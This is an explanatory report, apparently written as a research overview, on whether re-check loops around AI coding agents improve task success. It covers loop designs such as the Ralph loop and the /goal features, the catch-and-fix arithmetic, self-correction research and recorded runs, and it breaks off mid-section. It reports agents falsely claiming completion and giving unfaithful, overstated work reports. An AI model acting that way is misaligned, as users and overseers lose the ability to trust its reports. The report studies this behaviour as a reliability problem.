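# Do loops that make an AI agent re-check its finished work improve task success?

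## What a re-check loop is and how it works

A re-check loop is a program that runs around an AI agent and, when the agent reports that it has finished a task, sends it back to check the work and continue. The loop ends when a certain condition is met or after a set number of passes. Developers use these loops mostly with coding agents, which write and run software, because such agents sometimes report that a task is finished when it is not. The practice spread in late 2025 under the name "Ralph loop", and by May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had built a version of it into their coding products, Codex and Claude Code. Re-checking appeals to developers because it requires only money and time from them. Whether it improves the finished work depends a good deal on how the loop is built, and products that share the name differ in the design choices that affect the result.

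### Agent, harness, claim

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, receiving the results and acting again. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes how software calls the model, carries out the actions requested in its output, such as reading and editing files, and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels. This software, called the harness, also supplies the tools, manages the context window (the limited amount of text the model can take in at once) and decides when a run ends.

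The harness usually has to base that last decision only on the model's output. A completion claim is the agent's signal that the task is done, which can be an explicit message, an agreed marker word, or a turn in which the model calls no tool. A false completion is a completion claim made when the work does not meet the task's requirements.

An agent can easily report a task as done when it isn't. Parsons (2026), in *Ralph Loops*, describes a workshop exercise that starts from an unfinished Pomodoro timer, a Python program for timing work sessions. The program's start command writes the start time to a file, but no command tells the user how much time is left or whether the session is over. The first ticket in the backlog asks for a status command that does this. Suppose the agent writes the command, adds a test that starts a timer and reads the status a moment later, sees the test pass and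 reports the ticket as done. Suppose also that the command prints "-15 minutes left" for a 25-minute session started forty minutes ago. The report is then false, because the command doesn't properly handle a session that has ended, and the test misses the error because it only checks a session that has just started. In the actual workshop, Claude made a smaller mistake. It added the command and a test but didn't mark the ticket as done, which it noticed when Parsons made the same request again.

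### A minimal loop

Two loops are at work here, one inside the other. Armin Ronacher's essay *The Coming Loop* (June 2026) separates them clearly. Inside every coding agent the model calls a tool, takes in the result and calls another until it produces some answer. Outside it, the harness can decide whether that answer was really the end, and if not, continue the session, inject a message or start a new one. A re-check loop is of the outer sort. In pseudocode:

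```
context = [task]
for pass in 1 .. max_passes:
    claim = run_agent(context)      # tool calls until the agent claims completion
    if accept(claim, files):
        return "accepted"
    if clear_context:
        context = []
    context = context + [recheck_prompt]
return "stopped at the cap"
```

The call to `run_agent` runs the whole inner loop, which may take minutes or hours and adds everything the agent reads and writes to the context. The `accept` line is the completion gate, where the harness accepts, questions or rejects the agent's claim that it has finished. An ordinary coding agent is the special case in which `accept` always returns true, so the first claim ends the run. When `accept` returns false, the harness adds the re-check prompt and runs the agent again on the same files. As Parsons points out, those files persist even if the harness clears the context, so the next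 pass starts with any half-finished edits from the last one.

The cap is needed because some tasks are impossible and some conditions are never met. It also gives the loop a second way to end, which is reported differently from the first in a careful design. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) asks for named end states (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, exhausted) and insists that an exhausted budget never counts as success.

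Some features called loops are not re-check loops. Claude Code's `/loop` command, for instance, starts a new turn after a set time, whether or not the agent has said it is finished.

### What the designer has to choose

The pseudocode does not specify the text of `recheck_prompt`, the value of `clear_context` or the rule inside `accept`. Real loops differ almost entirely in how their designers set these three things.

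The re-check prompt can be the original task repeated word for word, which restates the requirements without suggesting that anything is wrong. It can also be an instruction to verify the work, which leaves the result open, or a rejection such as "this is not finished", which asserts that there is a fault without identifying it. The difference matters most when the work was already right, because an agent told to verify can check the work and stop, while an agent told that it has failed must either contradict the message or change something. A loop with a separate examiner can do better than any fixed prompt because it can send back a specific finding.

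An agent that keeps its context still has its test output, its failed attempts and its reasons for each decision, but the context keeps growing. In *autoregressive queens of failure*, Geoffrey Huntley compares the context window to computer memory that a program can fill but never free, except by opening a new window. He advises using one window per task and starting another when the agent misbehaves. Harnesses can instead shorten the context, which OpenAI calls compaction. Codex does this by summarising the conversation so far and dropping what looks less relevant. Huntley distrusts this too, and in Howe, Horthy and colleagues (2026), *The Great Loops Debate*, he compares repeated compaction to uploading and downloading the same video over and over, with a little lost each time.

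The alternative is a fresh restart, in which the agent begins a new session with empty context and has access to the earlier work only through files and version history. Dex Horthy, another speaker in that debate, describes a procedure in which each pass restates the desired state, inspects the code to find the current state, takes one step towards the target and then clears the conversation. The drawbacks are that every session uses tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill) on rereading the specifications, and that any information the agent did not write down in the last session is lost.

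Loops also differ in who or what judges the work. The agent can judge its own work, a separate model or session can act as a critic and return findings, or the harness can run an external check, such as a test, whose result does not depend on a model's opinion. Macedo orders the options in five levels: deterministic checks such as an exit code, rules such as a linter, slow evidence from the field, a model as judge, and a human. He warns designers not to treat a model's judgement as if it were a deterministic check, and where a model must judge, he wants it to be a different model from the one that did the work. He also classified the fifty loops in a public catalogue, the Loop Library, by their main form of verification. Half rely on deterministic checks, a fifth on rules, 22% on a model's judgement and a single loop on a human's. Macedo did not run any of the loops, so these figures describe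 only how people write them down.

Practitioners disagree about how good the deciding signal has to be. Ronacher thinks it doesn't have to be objective or binary, as long as it is useful enough to drive another iteration. Greg Pstrucha, in the same debate as Huntley and Horthy, objects that a second nondeterministic model adds its own uncertainty to the checking. The two may have different uses in mind. A rough signal is enough to keep a search for faster code going, because a benchmark will filter out the failures. If the signal also ends the loop, its errors carry over directly into the result.

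### Four loops in use

The best-known systems fill in the blanks as follows.

| System | What the agent gets for the next pass | Context | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph shell loop (2025) | The same prompt file | Cleared | The operator |
| Ralph plugin for Claude Code (December 2025) | The same prompt | Kept | The agent, by printing a promised phrase, or an iteration limit |
| Codex `/goal` (April 2026) | The goal, with an instruction to audit the work against evidence | Kept, compacted when long | The agent, or a budget |
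| Claude Code `/goal` (May 2026) | A second model's reason for "not yet met" | Kept | The second model |

The Ralph loop is Huntley's name for running a coding agent repeatedly on the same prompt. Tessl, a company that distributes skills for agents, dates his first description of it to May 2025. Dex Horthy (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, saw him present it at a meetup on 19 June and puts the blog post in July. That post, Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives the whole technique as one line of shell script:

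```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line pipes a file of instructions into the agent, waits for the agent to exit, and starts over indefinitely. The name comes from the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. There is no completion gate, because the script doesn't check the agent's output before starting over. Huntley calls for an outer controller to decide whether to continue, and treats the bare line as a teaching device. By his own account, he was largely the controller himself. He watched the output, threw away the to-do list when it went wrong, and sometimes had to choose between resetting a broken codebase and writing new prompts to rescue it.

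Huntley's prompt also covers work other than re-checking. The agent has to study the specifications and a to-do file, pick the most important item, search the code before assuming that the item is missing, build it, run the tests for that part, update the file and commit. In most passes, the agent therefore does new work. The re-checking comes from a second prompt, for planning, under which the agent compares the source code with the specifications, looks for placeholders and adds what is missing to the to-do file. Parsons says that he made the same change in his own use, from requesting one feature again to requesting the next most important ticket. A long Ralph run involves many more hours of work and many more inspections than a single session, so nobody can tell from the finished product alone which of the two made the difference to Ralph's results.

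The term has since broadened. In *everything is a ralph loop* (January 2026), Huntley also counts prompting by hand as Ralph, as long as one process does one task per loop.

Anthropic's plugin moved the technique inside the Claude Code session. It uses a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish and can block it from finishing. According to the plugin's README, as mirrored on GitCode, the hook feeds the same prompt back to the agent, which finds its earlier work in the changed files and git history. The user sets a completion promise, such as the word COMPLETE, and the loop runs until the agent prints exactly that. Iterations are unlimited by default, and because the match is exact, the user can't add a second phrase for the agent to print when it is blocked. The README therefore recommends always setting a limit. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page lists 196,527 installs.

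The plugin sends an agent back only if it stops without printing the promised phrase, so an agent that prints the phrase at the end of its first pass finishes without any re-check. The timer agent in the earlier example would do this, because its test passes and it has no reason for doubt. The plugin also drops the fresh restart. Horthy complains that this misses the point of Ralph, which in his view was to divide work into small pieces, each with its own context window, and never to run forever.

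The two goal modes, product features that keep an agent working until it meets a stated condition, arrived within weeks of each other. According to Vaughan (2026), *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, Codex's `/goal` shipped in version 0.128.0 on 30 April 2026 and became generally available on 21 May. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that the user states an outcome, preferably one with a test or benchmark, such as bringing a response time below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests still pass. Codex stores this objective with the conversation. When a turn ends with nothing else pending and some budget left, Codex starts another turn. Its prompt requires the agent to compare the objective with concrete evidence (files changed, commands run, test results) before calling the goal complete. If an automatic turn contains no tool call, Codex suppresses the next one to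 keep the agent from looping without acting. At the budget limit, the agent should stop and summarise, and OpenAI, like Macedo, distinguishes this state from completion. The model that did the work also marks the goal complete. The evidence requirement is an instruction to that same model, and the guide describes no separate judge.

Claude Code's `/goal` followed in version 2.1.139 in May 2026, according to claude-core's online course *The /goal Command*. With this command, the working agent no longer decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that `/goal` uses a stop hook that consults a model, whereas the Ralph plugin matches a phrase. After each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one of Anthropic's Haiku models. The model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Met" and "impossible"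 both end the loop, while "not yet met" starts another turn with the reason as guidance. If the agent answers for several turns in a row without using a tool, the harness stops the loop and returns control to the user.

The small model calls no tools, so it cannot open a file or run a test. It judges only what the agent has already brought into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can show are met, such as a test command that exits without error. A turn limit works the same way. The user adds "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, the agent reports its progress against that limit, and the small model reads the report. In the timer example, if the condition were "all tests pass", the small model would read that all tests had passed and accept the work.

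As shipped, none of the four uses an external check alone to determine whether the work passes. In all of them, the agent runs tests if the user asks for them, but a model or a person reads the results. Users can add an external check themselves. Claude Code lets them write a stop hook that runs their own script, and Huntley uses hooks that reject a commit when it breaks a rule and print what to fix.

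### Why people expect loops to help, and why others doubt it

One argument for loops is that agents stop too early. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) argues that once the user has defined success, the agent no longer has to decide for itself when the work is "good enough" to stop. Huntley finds that Claude leans towards minimal and placeholder implementations, and suspects that training rewarded it for code that compiles. If stopping early is the problem, almost any prompt to continue should help somewhat, even from a loop that doesn't identify what is missing.

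The other argument supports only loops that restart with a fresh context window. Huntley puts the usable window at about 170,000 tokens and holds that results get worse as it fills up. In Horthy's description of this decline, an agent struggling with a failing test makes strange changes, then declares that the failure was there before or has nothing to do with its work. A new session does not carry that history. For the same reason, Anthropic recommends a reviewer with fresh context, which the main agent's reasoning has not influenced.

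The main doubt is that a model may miss the same error twice. An agent that overlooked the expired timer when it wrote the test may well overlook it again when told to verify its work. Clearing the context removes the earlier reasoning, but the same model can still misread the same ticket in the same way. In the workshop, Parsons cleared the context and asked for the ticket again, and the new session ran the tests and accepted the existing implementation. That was reasonable if the code was right, but the result would have looked the same if the tests had been too weak. A loop that compares code with a specification also can't repair the specification's intent, however many passes it makes. A month into building a programming language with Ralph, Huntley noticed that his own specification defined one keyword twice, for two opposing purposes.

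Extra passes may also introduce errors. Pstrucha roughly estimated in the debate that, with a 5% chance of error per iteration, ten to twenty iterations could reduce the chance of a correct result to half or less. The calculation gives about 60% after ten iterations and 36% after twenty, assuming that errors are independent and no later pass repairs an earlier error. Re-check loops are meant to make such repairs, so the estimate is of little use without a measure of how often they happen.

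## The arithmetic of when re-checking helps and when it harms

Pstrucha's estimate counted the errors that extra passes introduce but not the ones they repair. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives a short formula that includes both. The paper evaluates a commercial business-analysis agent, and its author runs the company that sells the agent. This conflict of interest matters for the paper's measurements but much less for the algebra, which anyone can check.

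### One re-check

Let p be the chance that the work is right when the agent first claims completion. Four more rates describe the re-check:

- c, the catch rate, is the chance that the re-check flags wrong work.
- r, the fix rate, is the chance that the agent repairs wrong work after a flag.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the chance that the re-check flags right work.
- b, the breakage rate, is the chance that the agent damages right work after a false alarm.

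The work can end up right in two ways. Either it was right and stayed right, which has probability p(1 − fb), or it was wrong and the loop caught and repaired it, which has probability (1 − p)cr. Therefore:

```
success after one re-check = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr
```

Subtracting p leaves a net gain of (1 − p)cr − pfb, so the loop helps only if the first term exceeds the second. A better agent makes fewer errors to repair and produces more correct work that the loop can break, so the same checker can help a weak agent and harm a strong one.

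Suppose c and r are both 0.5, f is 0.1 and b is 0.3. An agent with p = 0.60 gets 400 of 1,000 tasks wrong. The re-check flags 200 of these, and the agent repairs 100. The re-check also flags 60 of the 600 right results, and the agent breaks 18 of them. The net gain is 82 tasks, or 8.2 percentage points. At p = 0.95, only 50 results are wrong, so the agent repairs about 12 and breaks about 28, for a net loss of 1.6 points. These two cases, the limit derived below and the other unsourced worked figures in this section are this report's own calculations from assumed rates.

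If the false-alarm rate f is zero, as Dastidar found for one checker on a spreadsheet benchmark, the loop can waste money but can't lower the success rate. At the other extreme, a loop that answers every completion claim with "this is not finished" flags everything, so c and f are both 1. With r and b unchanged, this loop raises the success rate by 2 points at p = 0.60 and lowers it by 26 points at p = 0.95. An agent that stands by its work when told that it has failed would have a lower b, and so a smaller loss.

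Dastidar applies the formula to each step of a long task, where small differences multiply. With Pstrucha's 5% chance of error per step and the assumed rates, re-checking after each of ten steps lowers the chance that all ten succeed from about 60% to 51%. Without the false alarms, re-checking would raise that chance to 68%. Dastidar therefore expects useful loops to matter most on long tasks, but says the paper's data can't yet test this prediction.

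### Repeating the re-check

If the four rates stay the same on every pass, the result of one re-check becomes the p of the next. Success then stops changing when repairs and breakages balance, that is, when (1 − p)cr = pfb. Solving for p gives the level that endless repetition approaches:

```
limit = cr / (cr + fb) = 0.25 / 0.28 ≈ 0.89
```

This limit is also the break-even point for a single re-check. Every pass helps an agent that starts below it and harms one that starts above it. With the assumed rates, each pass closes 28% of the remaining distance to the limit.

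| Re-checks | Success from a 60% start | Success from a 95% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 68.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 74.1% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 83.6% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| Limit | 89.3% | 89.3% |

The starting success rate affects how quickly success reaches the limit, but not the limit itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same curve in different notation and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They repeated each question for five rounds, showing the model only its previous answer. A curve calculated from one round closely matched the later rounds, and accuracy converged to the same value when they varied the initial accuracy.

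*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the break-even point to decide when to skip the loop. For each question, the system estimates the chance that the first answer is right, and returns that answer unrevised if the chance is above the break-even point. A developer could in principle do the same with agent tasks and re-check only the hard ones, but would need a good estimate of p for each task before knowing the result.

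In practice, repeated re-checks are likely to do worse than the table shows, because c doesn't stay the same. The calculation assumes that the second re-check has the same 50% chance of finding an error that the first one missed. Suppose instead that the checker always sees half of the errors and never sees the other half. One re-check from a 60% start still reaches 68.2%, so the two checkers can't be told apart at that stage. But the second re-check reaches 72.1% instead of 74.1%, and the limit is about 75% instead of 89%. Even these figures assume that the checker can see all the damage that false alarms cause. If it misses some, unseen errors accumulate and success eventually declines with further passes.

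The expired timer is an unseen error if the agent's only check is a test that starts a new session. Running that test ten times finds no more than running it once. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the same pattern in a small model that learns from corrections over several rounds. The errors that its verifier can detect decrease while the others remain, and more remain when the model and its verifier tend to fail in the same way. A second opinion doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

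False alarms can also grow with repetition. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) compares one round of model review with two. True findings rose from 2.64 to 3.03 per reviewed item, while false ones rose from 5.23 to 8.47. In one case the reviewer found three real errors in the first round and then reported seven new findings, only one of which was real. The paper's explanation is that a reviewer under pressure to report something new will invent it once the easy errors are gone, so in the formula c falls and f rises.

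This is a little at odds with Yang and colleagues' finding that constant rates fit well. One likely reason is that a model asked a short question again can easily produce a different answer, so even a persistent error has another chance of being corrected. An agent that returns to a large set of files starts from what it built before and may not reconsider the part that is wrong.

### Running until a check passes

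Some loops send the agent back until a test or a judge accepts the work. The main danger in these loops is false acceptance, whose rate is 1 − c, the share of wrong work that the check doesn't flag. If the check accepts 5% of wrong attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A false-acceptance rate of 5% may well be too low an estimate. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) also points out that false acceptance compounds over retries, and reports the rate for its own checks. The checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results of the kinds that had guided the checks' repair, but they accepted 23.3% of results with new kinds of damage. At that rate, the chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong attempts would be 93%.

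Both calculations treat the attempts as independent. An ordinary test gives the same verdict on the same file every time, so an agent that resubmits an identical mistake gets no new chance to slip through. They also assume that all ten attempts are wrong, whereas a right one would normally end the loop. Iyengar gives a formula that allows for this. Let each attempt be right with probability p, and let the check accept right work with probability t and wrong work with probability e. If s is the chance that the check accepts an attempt at all, the chance of ending with right work within N attempts is:

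```
s = pt + (1 − p)e
success = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

The first factor is the share of accepted work that is right, which doesn't change with the number of attempts. The second is the chance that the check accepts something, which approaches 1 as attempts accumulate. Take a hard task with p = 0.10, a check that never rejects right work, and a 5% false-acceptance rate. A single attempt produces accepted work that is right 10% of the time and accepted work that is wrong 4.5% of the time. Ten attempts raise these figures to about 55% and 25%, and the remaining runs stop at the cap. The loop is clearly worth having if a wrong result does little harm, but it produces more than five times as many false completions as a single attempt.

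With unlimited attempts, success on this task would approach 69%. The ceiling is 95% when p is 0.5 and 17% when p is 0.01, so the check is least trustworthy on the hardest tasks. The loop also makes most of its attempts on these tasks. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the effect in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They generated 200 solutions per problem, accepted the first that passed the benchmark's original tests, and graded it with a larger hidden set of tests. The share of false acceptances grew with the number of attempts because models solved the easy problems early and the remaining ones were more prone to errors that the original tests missed. One accepted function was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list but turned decimals into integers, which the original tests missed because they contained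 only integers.

The right number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong result does. When Stroebl and colleagues counted an accepted error as four times as bad as a right solution is good, the best number was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even assuming computing was free. With a large enough penalty for errors, the best choice was not to attempt the task at all.

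False alarms do less harm in this kind of loop if every attempt starts from scratch, because rejecting a correct solution only leads to another attempt. They do more harm in a loop that keeps repairing the same files, because the agent may break working code each time it tries to fix a problem that isn't there.

Adding judges can also lower the share of accepted work that is right. Iyengar shows that a majority vote does this whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happens when most judges accept the same wrong answer, because voting then turns a probable false acceptance into a nearly certain one. Real judges met the condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions, so a developer would have to measure it for the task at hand.

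### How self-correction got its poor reputation

The debate over re-checking began before coding agents were common, when researchers asked whether a language model could improve a single answer by criticising it. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) argued in *Self-Refine* that it could. They had one model write an answer, then critique and revise it for up to four rounds. With GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores on seven tasks rose by about 20 points on average. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. On a task that asked for faster code, for example, the average score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round and reached 28.8 by the third.

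The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4 rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so its catch rate in the formula was close to zero. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions from the mathematics and code tasks. Bad feedback accounted for 94% of them and poor execution of good feedback for only 6%, which suggests the models could mostly fix an error once they knew what it was.

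Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several published gains to how researchers had run their tests. Some had used the answer key to decide when to stop, which set the false-alarm rate to zero because the model never had a chance to change a right answer. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. GPT-4, also without the key, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%. This is a real example of the p = 0.95 case above, with a larger loss, although the GPT-4 test covered only 200 questions.

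The size of the drop in accuracy depended on how the re-check prompt was worded. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after a prompt to review the answer and report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% after a prompt to verify whether the answer was correct. On common-sense questions, the second prompt lowered accuracy more than the first, so neither was safer in general.

Another gain disappeared when Huang and colleagues improved the first prompt. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision had raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. The original prompt didn't clearly say that all the concepts had to appear. After Huang and colleagues added this instruction, the first draft included 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. Much of the earlier gain had come from telling the model about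 this requirement during revision instead of in the first prompt.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself in general tasks through prompting alone. Correction did work when a reliable outside source, such as a code interpreter, supplied the feedback. It also worked for answers that are easy to check in parts, such as a list of politicians born in New York, where the model can verify one name at a time. Like Madaan and colleagues, they identified feedback as the main limit on self-correction.

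The experiments in this debate used models that are now several generations old, mostly on short questions, so their results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The distinction between a model's opinion and outside feedback still applies. A coding agent can run its program and get feedback that GPT-4 did not have when it reread its own arithmetic. But that feedback is only as reliable as the test, as the expired timer showed.

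### What a fair test needs

A test of a re-check loop should run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the loop, as *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) does in comparing 17 designs with a baseline. Both versions need the full requirements from the start, or the test may repeat the mistake with the missing instruction. It helps to grade the files when the agent first claims to be done and again at the end, because any difference between the two grades then comes from the re-check rather than a luckier first attempt.

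The agent should not see the grader, and the loop must not use it to decide when to stop. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed their false acceptances if they had used the same tests for both checking and grading.

Regressions need to be counted separately because loops with the same net gain can affect a stronger agent differently. The 8.2-point gain at p = 0.60 came from 100 repairs and 18 regressions per 1,000 tasks. A loop with 82 repairs and no regressions would show the same gain and would remain harmless with a stronger agent, but the first loop would start to lower the success rate once the agent got more than about 89% of tasks right before re-checking.

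The hardest requirement is to compare the loop with another use of the same money. Suppose the harness responds to a flag by discarding the work and starting an independent attempt, and the checker stays the same. The fix rate is then p and the breakage rate is 1 − p, so the net gain is p(1 − p)(c − f). At p = 0.60, this is 9.6 points, compared with 8.2 for repair. At p = 0.95, it is still a gain of 1.9 points, where repair lost 1.6. Discarding helps whenever the checker flags wrong work more often than right work. The advantage is smaller in practice because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time. Ten tries would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but the real figure was 61%. A new attempt may also cost more than a small repair, so the comparison has to match spending, not just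 the number of attempts.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of Python tasks. The model solved 56.6% at the first attempt and 68.8% with up to eight retries in which it saw its failed program and the test output. When it was instead given the original task again with no mention of the failure, it solved 74.9% and used about half as many output tokens. Feedback therefore appears to add 12.2 points compared with the first attempt, but the score with feedback is 6.1 points lower than with retries that omit it. A model that saw its failed program often returned a nearly identical one, which Verma calls anchoring.

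At 7 billion parameters the two methods were statistically tied, and across six model configurations the penalty shrank as the first attempts got better, so it may be small or absent in current frontier agents. Verma's retries also stopped as soon as the grading tests passed, which a real loop cannot do. A fresh restart does not by itself reproduce the better condition, because a Ralph loop clears the conversation but leaves the failed code in the files. Few evaluations of working agents include this kind of comparison at a matched token budget. Dastidar lists as a limitation that the study did not test several attempts by the same model with the same number of tokens.

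## What recorded runs show about false completion and self-checking

Researchers can estimate most of the rates in the catch-and-fix formula from recorded runs. A run's log and a grader's verdict together show whether the agent's completion claim was true, whether the agent had checked its work, and what it did about the errors it found. Researchers can't tell from a log how the same run would have gone with a different loop, so this evidence is better for describing the problem than for testing whether a loop fixes it.

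### How often failed runs end in a completion claim

In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents operated simulated robot arms on 30 tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. An episode ended only when the agent declared completion, gave up, or ran out of turns or time. A separate scorer judged the physical outcome without telling the agent. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own.

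*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports recorded runs of a computer-use agent, which operates a desktop from screenshots, on 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent ran on the model qwen3.7-plus and failed 71 tasks. It claimed success in 64 of those, ran out of steps in six, and hit a content filter in one. It had an explicit action for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Yet when the same model was asked in a separate stage, before any work began, whether tasks were possible, it correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible ones.

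These percentages measure how rarely an agent admits failure. For a completion gate, the relevant number is the share of completion claims that are false, because the gate receives only the claims, with no information about which runs failed.

| Agent | Failed runs that ended in a claim | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, robot control | 82.1% | 26.0% |
| Codex, robot control | 70.9% | 21.8% |
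| qwen3.7-plus agent, desktop tasks | 90.1% | 19.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, desktop tasks | not given | 55.1% |

UI-TARS, in the last row, is a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues used for comparison. For the three stronger agents, between a fifth and a quarter of claims were false, which puts p in the formula between 0.74 and 0.81. At p = 0.80, with the other rates assumed in the earlier examples, one re-check gains 2.6 points. For UI-TARS it would gain about 12 points, although a weak model probably also checks less accurately than those rates imply.

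Some agents admit failure more readily than others. *CodeActionBench* (2026), another test of agents that write code to control robots, requires agents to state whether they succeeded when they end an episode. Astra ended episodes with a correct assessment more often than the other agents tested, including when it had failed. Attempts that ended without a claim had hit a limit on time or tool calls, so a tight budget can make an agent seem less prone to claiming success than it is.

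Benchmark tasks are harder than much everyday work, and the agents in these tests had nobody to report to. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 real sessions between developers and coding agents from the SWE-chat collection. They took one complete work report from each session that had one. After they excluded reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't settle, 435 remained. One author compared each report with the log of the preceding work, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was unfaithful, meaning the log contradicted it or it went beyond what the log established.

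A report counts as unfaithful if it contains a single overstatement, even when the work itself is right, so that figure is not a rate of false completion. Yang and colleagues also examined a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. They sorted these claims into eleven subtypes under four headings: misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated task success and faulty technical explanations. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the claims. Because this set contains only errors that a user noticed, multiplying the two percentages would not give the share of everyday reports that falsely claim success.

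One of the cases resembles the expired timer. A user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before they were needed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded any piece of SQL that began with a comment, and all of the pieces began with one. Dealing with a challenged claim took 4.3 further user turns on average, and nearly 13 minutes of agent time. A re-check loop that caught such errors first would save the user that follow-up.

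### What the agent had seen before it claimed

Whether re-checking would help depends on why the agent failed. A prompt to verify could be enough if evidence of the failure was already in the agent's context or the agent could have found it with one command.

The robot episodes are the strongest evidence for re-checking. On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the last camera frames that the agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model with an empty context, so lack of ability can't explain most of its false claims. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without another observation after its last action, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. The judge's recognition rates cover only false claims, and a gate built on such a judge would also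 need to accept true ones.

Results on the desktop tasks were less encouraging. Kumar and colleagues found that a model judging from a single screenshot was ineffective at telling failures from successes. A likely reason is that a camera can see a block in the wrong place, while a wrong setting or a badly saved file often isn't visible on the final screen. In 59 of the 71 failed runs, the agent wrote something like "going in circles" or "not working" during the run, but 61 of the 64 false claims of completion mentioned no obstacle. Such remarks also appeared in 45% of successful runs, so they are weak evidence alone. An external monitor that combined them with other signals, such as output length and how the screen changed, raised an alarm in 42.3% of failures and 6.6% of successes. The number of output tokens alone ranked runs by risk nearly as well as the full set of signals, because failing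 runs tend to be long.

Coding agents that wrongly report success have usually checked their work first. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviews all 45 tasks that one agent, running on Kimi K3, failed in Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks. Every closing report stated that the agent had verified each requirement. In three runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its work, such as a fault in its own test. In the rest, its checks missed the error because they didn't cover the part that was wrong. The agent has to devise its own test of success in these tasks, so if it misreads the task, the test will contain the same mistake.

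Another model can make better use of an agent's log than the agent did. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the work report and the log and asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims. It scored about 80 on macro-F1 with only that request and 93 with instructions based on their categories. Macro-F1 is a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. This method only checks whether the report matches the log, so a report that truthfully describes a test that misses the error would pass.

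Checking each part of the work does not show whether the whole is right either. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after every grasp and placement in two of their interfaces. Reporting failed actions to Claude Code left its success rate at 73.3%. Automatic retries lowered it to 66.7%, and only 2 of 32 retries rescued a failed grasp. Each version covered only 60 episodes. The share of failures that ended in a false claim of completion fell from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16) with reports and 75.0% (15 of 20) with retries, but the number of false claims hardly changed.

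### Ten agents, replayed from their first complete solution

These studies grade the end of a run. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) also graded the middle, so we can follow an error from when it first appears until it is fixed or the run ends. They ran ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model attempted every task three times in the same harness, Terminus-2.

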